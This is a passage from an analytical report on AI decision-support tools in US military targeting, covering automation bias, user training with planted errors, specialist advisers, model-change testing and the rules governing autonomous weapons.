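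Supporters of the tools often answer such concerns by pointing out that a person approves each strike, but it matters more what that person can see, how long they have, and whether they can refuse without falling behind. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS he was confident that there is a human in the loop. He may well be right, though the Israeli officer with the 20-second reviews was in the loop too.

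The testimony is expert opinion and adds little evidence about how users behave. The Minab reports also suggest that the witnesses' concern is incomplete, because according to CNN's sources, the commanders had enough control to stop and check but decided to go ahead.

### A tool that warned aircrews

The clearest reported benefit comes from a tool that passes intelligence to aircraft crews and does not choose targets. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) describes testimony to a Senate committee in May by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command. On the first day of the campaign, a small team used AI to send top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to the crews of drones and other aircraft. The software lowered the information's classification so that it could appear in cockpits and ground control stations. Conley said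 that each transfer took the tool two or three seconds and would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes.

Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. The gain in speed is believable, and it is useful because an air-defence battery can move or open fire within 20 minutes. The number of aircraft saved is harder to know, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Conley published no figures, so for now the claim is weak evidence of a plausible benefit.

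Crews can also reasonably act on such a warning even when a target recommendation of the same reliability would not justify a strike. Suppose avoiding a real missile does 100 times as much good as a needless detour does harm. A crew should then turn away whenever the chance of a real threat exceeds about 1%. In the earlier truck example, a strike required a probability of at least 91%. Users who learn a single rule about how far to trust AI will get one of these cases wrong.

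One risk of the tool is that people no longer handle each item. Conley described them as "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". Crews who get used to fast warnings may also fall into automation bias and assume that a quiet display means a safe route.

### Early use of Maven in Syria and Somalia

In an older case, a correct detection led to a disastrous decision. In October 2019, US special forces raided the home of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept, draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to report that Maven's software detected a vehicle 300 metres away that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the American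 broadcaster NPR that they were driving home from work at an olive press.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Manson's reporting is the main source for Maven's role, so the evidence on that point is moderate at best. If the account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and without that detection there would probably have been no strike. People judged the vehicle to be a threat during a raid, when any approaching vehicle would have alarmed them. Better test results for the detector would not have helped the commander, who needed to know who was inside.

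Shabibi also examines Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. Its developers had trained models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Shabibi's main finding is that civilian harm increased when the US military introduced AI, with no evidence that AI reduced it. This gives reason to question the claim that such tools make strikes more precise, but it is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase.

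The main difficulty is that other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Looser rules can increase both the number of strikes and the risk each poses to civilians. If one strike in ten kills a civilian, an increase from 30 strikes a year to 60 would double the number of strikes that kill civilians from three to six, even if the software had no effect.

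Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing harm per strike and starting the comparison after March 2017, when the looser rules already applied. That would leave only nine months of data from before Maven, and perhaps too few strikes for a clear result. A better comparison would separate the strikes that Maven assisted from those it did not. But the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and having the software at a base does not mean anyone relied on it.

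Supervision may also have been lighter in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. If developers chose Somalia partly for that reason, they introduced Maven where civilians were already at greater risk. The study is therefore moderate evidence against a large early benefit and weak evidence that AI made strikes more dangerous. It has no direct evidence on how operators treated Maven's output.

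### Over-reliance by a user and risks accepted by a command

Reports about AI in war often use "automation bias" for any case in which people approve the software's mistakes. The term fits a user who has the time and information to catch an error but trusts the tool instead, not one whose commander has allowed 20 seconds for review or has already decided that one error in ten is acceptable.

An invented example shows the difference between errors caused by over-reliance and errors caused by time pressure. A tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer who has 20 minutes and the full file for each recommendation catches 70 of the errors and misses 30. A reviewer who trusts the tool too much, with the same time and files, catches 30 and misses 70. The 40 extra missed errors come from individual over-reliance. If the commander cuts the time to 20 seconds, the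 careful reviewer catches only 10 errors and misses 90. These 60 extra missed errors come from the faster pace, because the reviewer's attitude to AI has not changed.

In a real headquarters, the causes overlap. Someone who has spent months approving targets in seconds may keep doing so when there is more time. Commanders can also over-rely on a tool, for example by assuming the software will always be as accurate as it was in one sample. Investigators can still tell the causes apart if they know how long reviewers had, whether the reviewers opened the source data, and what instructions they had about acceptable errors.

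The public evidence from Gaza and Minab suggests that commanders' decisions contributed more to errors than operators trusting the tools too readily, although secrecy makes this conclusion tentative. In the Patriot accidents of 2003, crews likewise did what the Army had trained them to do. A course on automation bias might prevent many of the 40 errors in the example, but preventing the other 60 would require a commander to allow more time or ask for fewer targets.

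## Training and education for users without a technical background

Better training could prevent some of the errors that come from trusting a tool too much, but the United States has so far handed out AI tools much faster than it has taught people to use them. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial chatbots, in December 2025, and 1.5 million people were using it by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). About 50,000 people had signed up for training, or one for every 30 users, and there was still a waiting list. Graham (2026) reports in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that a year after the launch, a defence training board was still working on some "very basic" requirements.

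Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, did not seem worried by the gap. He said the platform was for "the average employee", not for troops in Central Command, and compared its rules with those for a web browser, which also forbid certain uses. The stakes do seem lower in office work, because someone who asks a chatbot for a job description can read the draft and correct it. But rules about permitted uses don't help anyone recognise a wrong answer, and people may carry habits from office work into a headquarters. Michael says every combatant command (the headquarters that run American military operations) now has access to AI.

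### General courses and warnings

A general AI literacy course covers what applies to most AI tools: their accuracy changes with conditions, they can give confident but false answers, and users can ask for their test results. When the U.S. Department of War announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, it described "comprehensive training" as a way to extend the platform's benefits to the whole force. DefenseScoop had earlier reported warnings that the department seemed to lack rigorous training and evaluation before the release.

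Giving every GenAI.mil user a day of classroom training within a year would take only 300 instructors. Each could reach 5,000 people by teaching 25 a day for 200 days. The larger demand would be on the users' own time, at 1.5 million working days.

The benefit of a day of general teaching is less clear. An analyst wouldn't learn from it how often a particular detector is wrong at dusk, and it might increase reliance on AI, which was highest among people with a little AI knowledge in Horowitz and Kahn's survey.

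The shortest lesson is a warning that some of the software's labels may be wrong. Australian trainee officers heard such a warning before an experiment in which they seemed to ignore the labels. Instructors would do better to explain which labels are likely to be wrong, and when.

Users want more training. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps' inaugural agentic and genAI workshop spotlighted need for training* (2026) describes a four-day event in March 2026 on generative AI and on AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The event had 350 participants and 102 companies. Many attendees complained of a lack of instruction, and Major Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said that training had repeatedly come up as the most important need.

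Clark also said that Marines who don't trust the technology won't use it. That is probably true, but raising trust would be a poor goal for a course, because an instructor can do it by showing only the tool's successes. Trainees will then accept more wrong recommendations along with the right ones.

### Learning a particular tool

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes a workshop where airmen learned about GenAI.mil by using it. Facilitators showed how to use plain English to build an agent that draws on a single official document, such as the rules on dress and appearance. This is a good first lesson for people without technical training because they can check the agent's answers against the document. They could also ask about something the document doesn't cover to see whether the agent makes up a rule.

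Josh Marcuse of Google, whose Gemini chatbot was the first on the platform, praised the workshop and said that nobody learns AI from slides. Practice does seem more useful than slides for learning to spot a bad answer. But a company that supplies a tool has less reason to dwell on the tool's failures, so somebody else should probably teach users about them.

Training on Maven has become more limited as access has grown. According to Terrill, the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access and training in August 2025 and held a training summit a year later. When it opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, it directed users to training materials on a secure website and encouraged each command to appoint someone to lead the work. A reservist with a new account may therefore learn mostly alone, whereas soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps worked beside the companies' engineers.

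Users can also learn a tool's controls without learning to judge its output. A Marine could probably learn in an hour how to reject a target in Maven's workbench, but deciding which targets to reject requires some idea of how the detector fails.

What users learn about a tool may also stop being true. Clark said that systems near the front often run smaller, less capable models because power, cooling and weight are limited there. A Marine who has learned how far to rely on the headquarters version could then be given a weaker model that shows the same map symbols. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that GenAI.mil users gained military versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. By June, the department had already created more than 100,000 agents for particular tasks. No course could cover each agent, so users need to know which documents an agent draws on and whether anyone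 has tested it on their kind of question.

### AI in officer education

War colleges and staff colleges have their students for months, which is long enough to teach AI as part of planning and targeting, but some of the AI teaching they now offer is much shorter. The U.S. Naval War College held a day of AI workshops for incoming students on 30 July 2026, with talks on subjects including cybersecurity and law. The speakers included representatives of the Pentagon's AI office and the Navy's legal branch.

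The next day's conference was for teachers. It was planned as a small gathering to share good practice, but 265 people registered, including some from other military colleges. Sessions covered course design, preparing class discussions and wargaming. The conference may do more for future users than the student workshops, because a teacher who learns to use AI well in a planning exercise can repeat the exercise with every class.

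Some officers learn by building tools. Two majors at the U.S. Naval War College developed an AI wargaming tool during their course. The Naval Postgraduate School in California is also involved in hackathons, where teams build prototypes in a few days. Vance (2026), in *Marine Corps to Hold Joint MCU-NPS AI Learning Initiatives Hackathon*, describes a four-day event in September for building tools to improve military education. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Calling Message for Convening of a United States Marine Corps Artificial Intelligence Hackathon* announced a five-day event at the school in October, with one track for building GenAI.mil agents.

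Building an AI agent at a hackathon could teach non-specialists a lot about how agents fail, such as when a source document is out of date. Mock training similarly helped participants in Mahmood and colleagues' study. But hackathons tend to attract people who are already interested in AI, and they reach few of the officers who will only see a tool's output.

Instructors at the US Army War College have used classes and strategic wargames to try out what they call the "neocentaur" model of combined human and machine thinking. An article for the Modern War Institute argues that deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, is preferable to purely generative AI when lives are at stake. Repeatable output can still be wrong, but it would help with teaching because an instructor could show every class the same error.

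Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered broader changes to military education on 9 November 2026. *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms* (Parry, 2026) reports that war and staff colleges must introduce standardised wargames or comprehensive examinations at the end of their courses, and create teaching posts for officers who have recently commanded operations. A Chinese news report, *美防长宣布军事教育改革 拥抱21世纪战争工具* (2026), adds that competitive, AI-assisted wargames will be among the assessments replacing long theoretical papers as the main final test, and that results will affect students' grades and rankings.

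Whether these wargames teach good judgement about AI will depend on the scoring. If the software is usually right and students are marked only on winning, they can do well by accepting nearly everything it recommends. Umpires could plant some faulty advice and mark separately how students handle it.

West Point also teaches its cadets about AI. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than young civilians did, but that comparison can't show that the teaching was the reason.

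### RAND's proposal for the Air Force

Officer education can also come too early. A major who studies AI at a staff college may not join a targeting staff until two years later, when the tools have changed. In August 2026 RAND, an American research institute, proposed that the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, offer "just-in-time" training through stackable certificates, which people earn in sequence, each adding to their qualifications.

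Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) explains that the certificates would cover AI, data literacy and cyber-enabled operations, and that the department would tailor them to career fields. An intelligence officer might earn one certificate in interpreting data, a second in how image detectors fail, and a third in Maven shortly before joining a targeting staff. Officers and warrant officers would come first, and the framework could later serve enlisted and civilian staff. Warrant officers, a group the department recently re-established, could study while doing their normal jobs.

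RAND found a lack of assessments of such certificates in armed forces and government, so it recommends pilot programmes that measure outcomes before any wider adoption. These pilots are probably the most important part of the proposal. RAND also suggests considering certificates in promotions and assignments. This would help the department keep skilled people, but it would also give officers a reason to collect certificates whether or not they learned anything. The pilots would need to show that certificate holders make better decisions with the tools.

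Starting with officers is harder to defend, because many of the people who monitor the screens are enlisted. On the Vincennes, a petty officer kept reporting that the airliner was descending.

### Practice with a tool that fails

Army research psychologist Hay argues in the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* that Army units should train with AI that is "wrong, slow, or silent". Hay compares introducing AI hastily to the way the M16 rifle was introduced in Vietnam. Soldiers received the rifle with little training and no cleaning kits, and it jammed in firefights.

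Hay worries that users may accept an answer without checking it, gradually lose the ability to think a problem through, or shift responsibility to the software. Commanders have a career incentive to do the last of these, because one who trusts their own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, whereas one who followed the AI can say that they used the most advanced tool available. Training will not remove that incentive unless superiors also stop rewarding commanders for shifting responsibility.

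Hay draws partly on NASA flight-deck experiments in which some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked to one another less before deciding. Instructors should therefore test whole teams as well as individuals. They should also record whether anyone voices a doubt and what happens next, because an officer on the Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be commercial and the ship still fired.

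Hay wants the Army to run such practice at its combat training centres, where units fight realistic mock battles, and in wargames at military colleges. Researchers could vary how much sleep soldiers have had, how fast they must work, and whether the tool displays confidence scores, ranked lists or colours. Hay argues for this because nobody fully knows how automation bias will affect Army units under the stress of combat, and because results from civilians may not apply to soldiers.

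Hay likens this to practising with a map and compass for when GPS fails. The comparison works well for a tool that stops working but less well for one that is wrong, because a false label looks just like a true one and is therefore harder to notice than a blank screen. Units therefore need two exercises, one with the software switched off and one with errors hidden in its output.

### An exercise with nine correct labels and one error

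An instructor gives a class of image analysts ten pictures of vehicles that the software has labelled "rocket launcher". Nine labels are correct, but the tenth vehicle is a truck carrying irrigation pipes, which anyone can see by enlarging the picture. The analysts accept or reject each label and write down why.

A single round says very little about any one analyst. Someone who rejects one label at random has a one-in-ten chance of catching the error, and someone who has taken such courses before will be suspicious of the last picture. The instructor should therefore run the exercise many times with new pictures, move the error around, and include some rounds with no errors and others with two or more. After 100 pictures, with 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, four analysts might have these results:

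| How the analyst works | Wrong labels rejected (of 10) | Correct labels rejected (of 90) | Right decisions (of 100) | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Rejects ten labels at random | 1 | 9 | 82 | 99 |
| Rejects at the slightest doubt | 8 | 30 | 68 | 50 |
| Enlarges and checks each picture | 7 | 3 | 94 | 33 |

In the last column, accepting a wrong label counts for ten points and rejecting a correct one counts for one, the same ratio as in the earlier strike example.

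The instructor needs to count both the wrong labels and the correct labels that each analyst rejects. Graded on overall accuracy alone, the analyst who accepted every label without looking at a picture would score 90%. If only the errors caught counted, the most suspicious analyst would rank first, despite dismissing a third of the real launchers. When a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed launcher, the suspicious analyst does better than the one who accepted every label, but the analyst who checked the pictures does better than both.

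The instructor should also record how long each decision took and whether the analyst enlarged the picture. The written reasons matter because an analyst who rejected the pipe truck over an odd shadow was lucky and may well accept the next one.

Repeating the exercise at the pace of a real shift could show whether analysts who miss errors at that pace lack skill or only time.

Choosing how often the tool should be wrong in training is difficult. If it is normally wrong on two pictures in 100, analysts must look at about 500 pictures to see ten errors. Instructors can include more errors in the first sessions to show trainees what they look like, but should tell them that they have done so. The Australian ship-classification experiments found that people judge a tool largely by its most recent results, so an analyst who has just watched a detector fail half the time may go back to work distrusting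 a good one. Later sessions should use the real error rate, without warning trainees which pictures the tool gets wrong.

### Telling whether training works

Demand for training is the easiest thing to measure. The Tinker workshop drew an overflow crowd, the Naval War College's conference had 265 registrations, and GenAI.mil's training had a waiting list. Satisfaction ratings would show whether people enjoyed a course, and a written test would show whether they remembered that AI makes mistakes. But an analyst could rate the course highly, pass the test and still accept the AI's label for the pipe truck.

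The number of people who use a tool is also weak evidence of their skill. Fortune (2026) noted in June that it was still unclear whether the work Pentagon staff produced with AI was good.

Instructors can plant errors in all four kinds of training, though the errors should suit what the trainees are learning. These are some examples:

| Training | What trainees practise | An error to plant |
|---|---|---|
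| General AI literacy | Questioning an AI tool's answers | A false sentence in a chatbot's summary of a report the trainees have |
| Instruction on one tool | Working with its controls and output | A two-day-old enemy position that looks current on the map |
| Officer education | Planning and deciding with AI advice | A plan that sends aircraft beyond their fuel range |
| Practice with a failing tool | Carrying on when the AI is wrong or absent | Several unannounced errors, then a shutdown |

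An armed force could test whether a course causes people to catch more errors by teaching a randomly chosen half of a group, testing everyone, and then teaching the other half. Classes of ordinary size may be too small for this. If 18 of 30 trained analysts catch a planted error and 12 of 30 untrained analysts do, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 25 points either way. With 100 analysts in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same difference would be fairly convincing. Giving each analyst several errors to find would also help.

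Trainees should be tested some weeks after the course, because those who do well with the tool on the final afternoon may retain little of what they learned. In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia cite a warning from research on science and engineering education against mistaking short-term performance for learning. They also cite a study in which AI by itself could leave learners remembering less.

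Military colleges can measure how students handle AI by planting an error in a final wargame and counting how many students find it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the effect of professional military education on leaders' thinking becomes clear only years later, when they apply it, often under uncertainty. This is a fair point about judgement in general, but it gives colleges little reason to delay such a test.

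### What soldiers must still be able to do unaided

Planted errors are only useful if trainees know the task well enough to find them. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, asks Army leaders to draw a "competence line" that divides military tasks into those machines should take over, those people and machines should share, and those soldiers must be able to do without help. Commanders would then train and assess soldiers accordingly. Reid supports AI and thinks the Army needs its speed, but wants soldiers to be able to fight when the systems are wrong or unavailable.

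In the truck example, software might search thousands of images on its own and rank targets with the staff, but the analyst would still need to be able to recognise a launcher in an unlabelled picture. Other specialties would need their own division of work between people and software. SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps* examined 131 officer specialties and found that existing AI tools would affect all of them, and could heavily affect up to 64% of the daily work in some.

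Some of this work is surely worth handing over. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and five with it. Few officers need to be good at writing such reports by hand. However, some of the 195 hours saved would have been spent reading the papers behind the report, and an officer who has not read them will find it harder to notice a false sentence in the draft. Before giving a task to software, leaders should therefore ask what else people learn by doing it.

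Augier and Porchia take three terms from a medical paper to describe what can go wrong when people use AI. In deskilling, people lose a skill they once had. In never-skilling, they fail to develop it, and in mis-skilling, using AI reinforces incorrect ways of working. An experienced analyst at risk of deskilling needs regular practice without the detector. A recruit should learn to recognise vehicles before using the detector. Mis-skilling is harder to address, because practice will make it worse if instructors use the same software's labels as the answer key. Instructors need pictures whose contents someone has confirmed by other means.

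A loss of skill can be hard to see while the tool is working well. The detector in the earlier example is right 90% of the time at noon and 60% at dusk. Suppose the analyst's accuracy slips from 77% to 65%. At noon, an analyst who follows the detector is still right 90% of the time, so the unit notices nothing. At dusk, the probability that the analyst and the detector are right when they agree drops from 0.83 to 0.74, because the analyst has become a weaker check. If the detector stops working, the analyst will make 12 more mistakes in every 100 pictures than before.

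Hay fears a similar decline in command judgement, with leaders who can act quickly but struggle to adapt when the software fails or an enemy deceives it. Hay also points to research in which people using generative AI produced work that was more polished but more alike, which could make units easier to predict. The evidence for a decline in judgement comes from preliminary studies in education and cognitive science and from research on aircrew, so the concern is reasonable but not established for commanders. AI might also improve commanders' judgement if staffs used the time it saves to war-game their plans properly.

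Regular practice without AI is the usual response to these fears, and Hay and Reid both support some form of it. It seems likely to work for a skill such as recognising vehicles, which an instructor can test directly. But it takes time, and during real operations it can also reduce accuracy. At noon, an analyst who judged 20 pictures without the detector would make about 2.6 more mistakes than the detector would.

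Having analysts decide before they see the software's label would avoid most of that problem and keep them in practice. If the unit later learns what the vehicles were, it can also check the analysts' first answers to see whether anyone's skill is slipping.

Commanders need a different exercise because they seldom identify vehicles themselves. The staff could give a commander the underlying reports without the software's ranked list, and ask which targets to attack first and what information is missing. They could then show the commander the list and discuss how it differs from the commander's answers. Some differences would be the commander's mistakes and others the software's, and a commander who can't tell them apart would know to practise that next.

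Armed forces also need to find out how often people need this practice, which probably varies a lot between tasks. They could test analysts one, three and six months after their last session without the detector, and use the results to schedule the next session before accuracy falls too far.

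## Specialists, procedures and rules that support the user

Practice keeps an analyst's skills from fading, but an analyst on a night shift can't find out how well a detector spots objects under the local trees, or whether someone replaced the model last week. Armed forces can assign specialists to find this out, and add checks that don't depend on each user remembering to make them.

CSET's 2025 report recommends five steps to commanders: set criteria for when a unit may use a tool, train and qualify its operators, certify the unit repeatedly, appoint a responsible AI officer, and document incidents. CSET notes that all five concern people and organisations rather than the technology. The steps are based mostly on analogies with existing practice, such as safety officers and mishap reports, so they are sensible but largely untested.

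### People the user can ask

In December 2025 the US Army announced 49B, a career field for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. The first selection began in January 2026 through a voluntary transfer programme, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*. Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025) gives October 2026 as the chosen officers' expected transfer date. If the Army kept to that schedule, the first of them have only just started.

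An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the new field would provide "in-house AI and machine learning experts" for a more data-focused force. That purpose is much broader than helping a targeting staff judge a detector, and many of these officers could end up building tools or managing data instead.

The Army's new robotics technicians will have a more specific role, advising commanders on how best to use autonomous systems during operations (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). The first ten had graduated by early October (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*). They specialize in drones and robots, but a similar adviser could work alongside Maven users.

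Engineers from the companies know the software best, and soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps worked beside them for years. The Army's Detachment 201, which gained three more technology executives in June 2026, is instead meant to bridge the gap between the armed forces and industry (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). These executives can tell the Army what companies offer, but they are unlikely to be in the headquarters when a user sees a label that looks wrong.

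CSET's responsible AI officer would be a member of the unit, much like a weapons safety officer. This officer would answer operators' questions, pass on new research and guidance, and report incidents. The table sets out what each kind of specialist could do for a targeting staff.

| Specialist | Before a decision | During it | Afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical officer | Tests the tool on local images and tells users where it is weak | Explains odd output | Looks for patterns in the errors | The Army is creating the officers; these duties are one possible use of them |
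| Vendor engineer | Sets up the software and teaches its controls | Fixes faults | Changes the software | In use in some units |
| Responsible AI officer | Teaches users and passes on guidance | Answers questions | Documents incidents and reports them | Proposed by CSET |

Britain has similarly named Responsible AI Senior Officers, who produced the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry has also had an outside panel on AI ethics since 2021. Senior officials can set policy across an organisation, whereas CSET wants someone operators can go to with questions.

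None of these specialists should decide whether to strike. A vendor engineer's employer benefits when the unit keeps using the product, so somebody else should judge whether it works well enough.

There may also be too few specialists. American forces struck about 342 targets a day in the campaign against Iran. If users had a question about one target in ten, and each question took a technical officer half an hour, the questions would take about 17 hours a day. Two officers on 12-hour shifts could manage that, but would have little time left for testing. At 500 targets a day, the questions would take 25 hours, more than the two officers' combined 24.

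In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI experts faster, and ordered work to begin on a reserve of experts from outside government. These reserve experts could help diagnose a technical fault, but an expert called in for a crisis would first have to learn the unit's targets and terrain.

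### One doubtful label and the checks around it

The truck from the earlier example is again under trees at dusk. The detector labels it "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.87, but the analyst thinks the truck is carrying irrigation pipes.

The first check should be a set of written limits on the tool's use, in place before the shift starts. For example, a commander could allow analysts to pass on the detector's labels after a quick look by day in open country, but at dusk or under trees have them treat a label only as a suggestion of where to look. CSET compares such limits to the special instructions that commanders already issue, and wants the limits changed or withdrawn as conditions change. Its example is a Navy close-range defence gun with an automatic firing mode that crews may switch on only under strict conditions.

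Limits on a tool's use can also depend on the user. CSET argues that a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer should not be given to a senior commander, who may lack the background to notice missing or invented details.

At least one American headquarters revises such limits often. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said in October that his staff decide "daily and weekly" what AI agents may do alone, and that for now a person remains involved in all the agents' work (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). It is much less clear how often targeting staffs set limits like the one on dusk.

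The commander needs local test results to set the limit. A technical officer might run the detector on 50 dusk pictures of vehicles whose identity someone has confirmed. If it gets 30 right, its accuracy is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This is enough to show that the detector is much less accurate at dusk than at noon, when it gets 90% right. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 pictures, which few units could collect. A unit could photograph its own launchers under the same trees, although the enemy's may look different and be better hidden.

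Soldiers and engineers in the 18th Airborne Corps did some testing of this kind. CSET wants much more of it, with "frequent if not continuous" assessments of both the unit and the software. Trump's memorandum called for standard test methods by early October 2026 and for plans that include an AI test range. A national range would help developers find faults, but it can't reproduce every unit's weather and terrain.

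Under the commander's limit, the launcher label isn't enough to move the truck to the next step. Using the earlier accuracy figures, the detector has only a 0.31 chance of being right when it disagrees with the analyst at dusk. The analyst asks for a pass by a radar that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are independent of the detector's and the analyst's. If the radar also indicates a launcher, the probability that the truck is one rises to 0.80, still below the illustrative strike threshold of 0.91. If the radar indicates an ordinary truck, the probability falls to 0.05 and the staff can turn to something else.

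US doctrine already requires positive identification. A stricter rule, which is not among CSET's five recommendations, would require staff to confirm every AI label with a source the software has not used. If each extra pass took 15 minutes, checking all 342 targets would take about 86 hours of sensor time a day, while checking only the most doubtful tenth would take under nine hours. A real launcher might also fire or drive away while the staff wait. It therefore seems better to require a second source only in conditions where the software has done badly in local tests, and to let commanders make exceptions when troops are under attack.

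The analyst then records a reason, such as "dusk, trees, pipes visible, radar negative". At 30 seconds each, reasons for 342 targets a day would take the staff less than three hours in total. The unit should ask for a reason when users accept a label as well as when they reject it, because otherwise accepting becomes the quicker choice for a tired analyst. Some people will type "looks good" every time, but an investigator could still learn something from those entries.

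CSET recommends routinely recording how a unit uses a tool and how well the tool works. A Senate committee has proposed that AI systems keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These records would not show why an analyst agreed with the software, so a unit would still need the analyst's written reason.

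The last step is an incident report. A detector that is right 60% of the time makes too many errors for anyone to read a separate report on each. The unit can use its log to count the errors that analysts catch immediately. A wrong label that reached the commander's list deserves a report even if nobody fired, and so does a new kind of error.

CSET wants the responsible AI officer to write these reports and send them to a central collection that operators and researchers can search. It suggests publishing some of them so that other armed forces and civilians can learn from them. In 2025 the Pentagon was still developing its reporting process. The Senate committee's draft would create a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

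Reports do little good unless they reach users. Army testers knew before 2003 that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but crews did not learn about it in training. The responsible AI officer would also have an incentive to hold back, because the reports would cover the officer's own unit and perhaps its commander's decisions.

A commander in a hurry can skip any of these checks. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. Each procedure therefore needs a rule about who may waive it, and the record should include the name of anyone who does and their reason.

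### When the model behind the screen changes

A user who has learned how a detector behaves knows only one version of it. Developers can replace the model overnight without changing the map, boxes or buttons.

The new model may be better overall and still be worse in the conditions that matter to a particular user. Suppose the old detector is right 90% of the time at noon and 60% at dusk, while the new one is right 94% of the time at noon and 50% at dusk. If four-fifths of the pictures are taken at noon and the rest at dusk, overall accuracy rises from 84% to 85.2%. The developers can truthfully announce an improvement, but an analyst who still gives the detector's dusk results the limited trust the old model had earned will now be relying on a coin toss.

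A new model can also change what the scores mean. If a unit reviews every label scored below 0.80 by hand and the new model generally gives higher scores, people will review fewer doubtful labels under the same rule.

Users will probably be slow to notice when a tool's accuracy changes. The Australian students who classified ships got perfect feedback after every answer, but their estimates of the adviser's accuracy still lagged when it changed. Staff who rarely learn whether a label was right could take far longer. Users who remember an old model's failures may also keep rejecting a much better one.

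A unit could save a few hundred pictures with confirmed answers and run both the old and new models on them before the switch. The technical officer could then tell users which errors have disappeared and which are new, and the commander could keep the strictest limits until the unit had its own results for the new model. The unit could also keep the old version available and go back to it if the new one did badly. CSET argues for repeated certification because conditions in the field change, but a new model is just as good a reason to test again.

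Replacements are likely to become more frequent. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to change their buying procedures so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. He also ordered that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the federal government knows and approves. This should prevent some unexpected changes, but the official who approves a change may be far removed from the analyst who relies on the tool. A further rule could require that users hear about the change before their next shift.

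A unit can also lose a model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess the memorandum's requirement that agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Many observers see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude has worked with Maven. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, which would allow time to test a replacement. Still, a unit that loses a familiar model has the same problem whether the company or the government ended the contract.

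CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the government should own the software that coordinates its drones and weapons, because a capability this important should not depend on a chief executive's decisions. Companies would still build the software, and the armed forces could connect any approved supplier's products to it. This would reduce dependence on one vendor, but the armed forces would need experts as much as before. Easier switching between suppliers would also mean more changes for units to test and users to learn.

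### What the rules cover

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. A revised version took effect in January 2023 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). The revised directive covers autonomous weapons but not tools that recommend a target and wait for a person's approval, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds. DefenseScoop reported at the time that it also excludes cyber capabilities.

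Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The order set off a debate about definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favoured an update over a complete rewrite. CSIS argues that people still read the directive as about drones and missiles, and wants it to cover software that chooses targets and directs weapons.

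The CSIS definition would still apply only to software that acts without further human intervention. It would cover a future version of Maven that launched attacks by itself, but not the present one, in which a person approves each target. The directive would need a different test to cover decision-support tools, perhaps one based on how much the tool contributes to a decision to use force.

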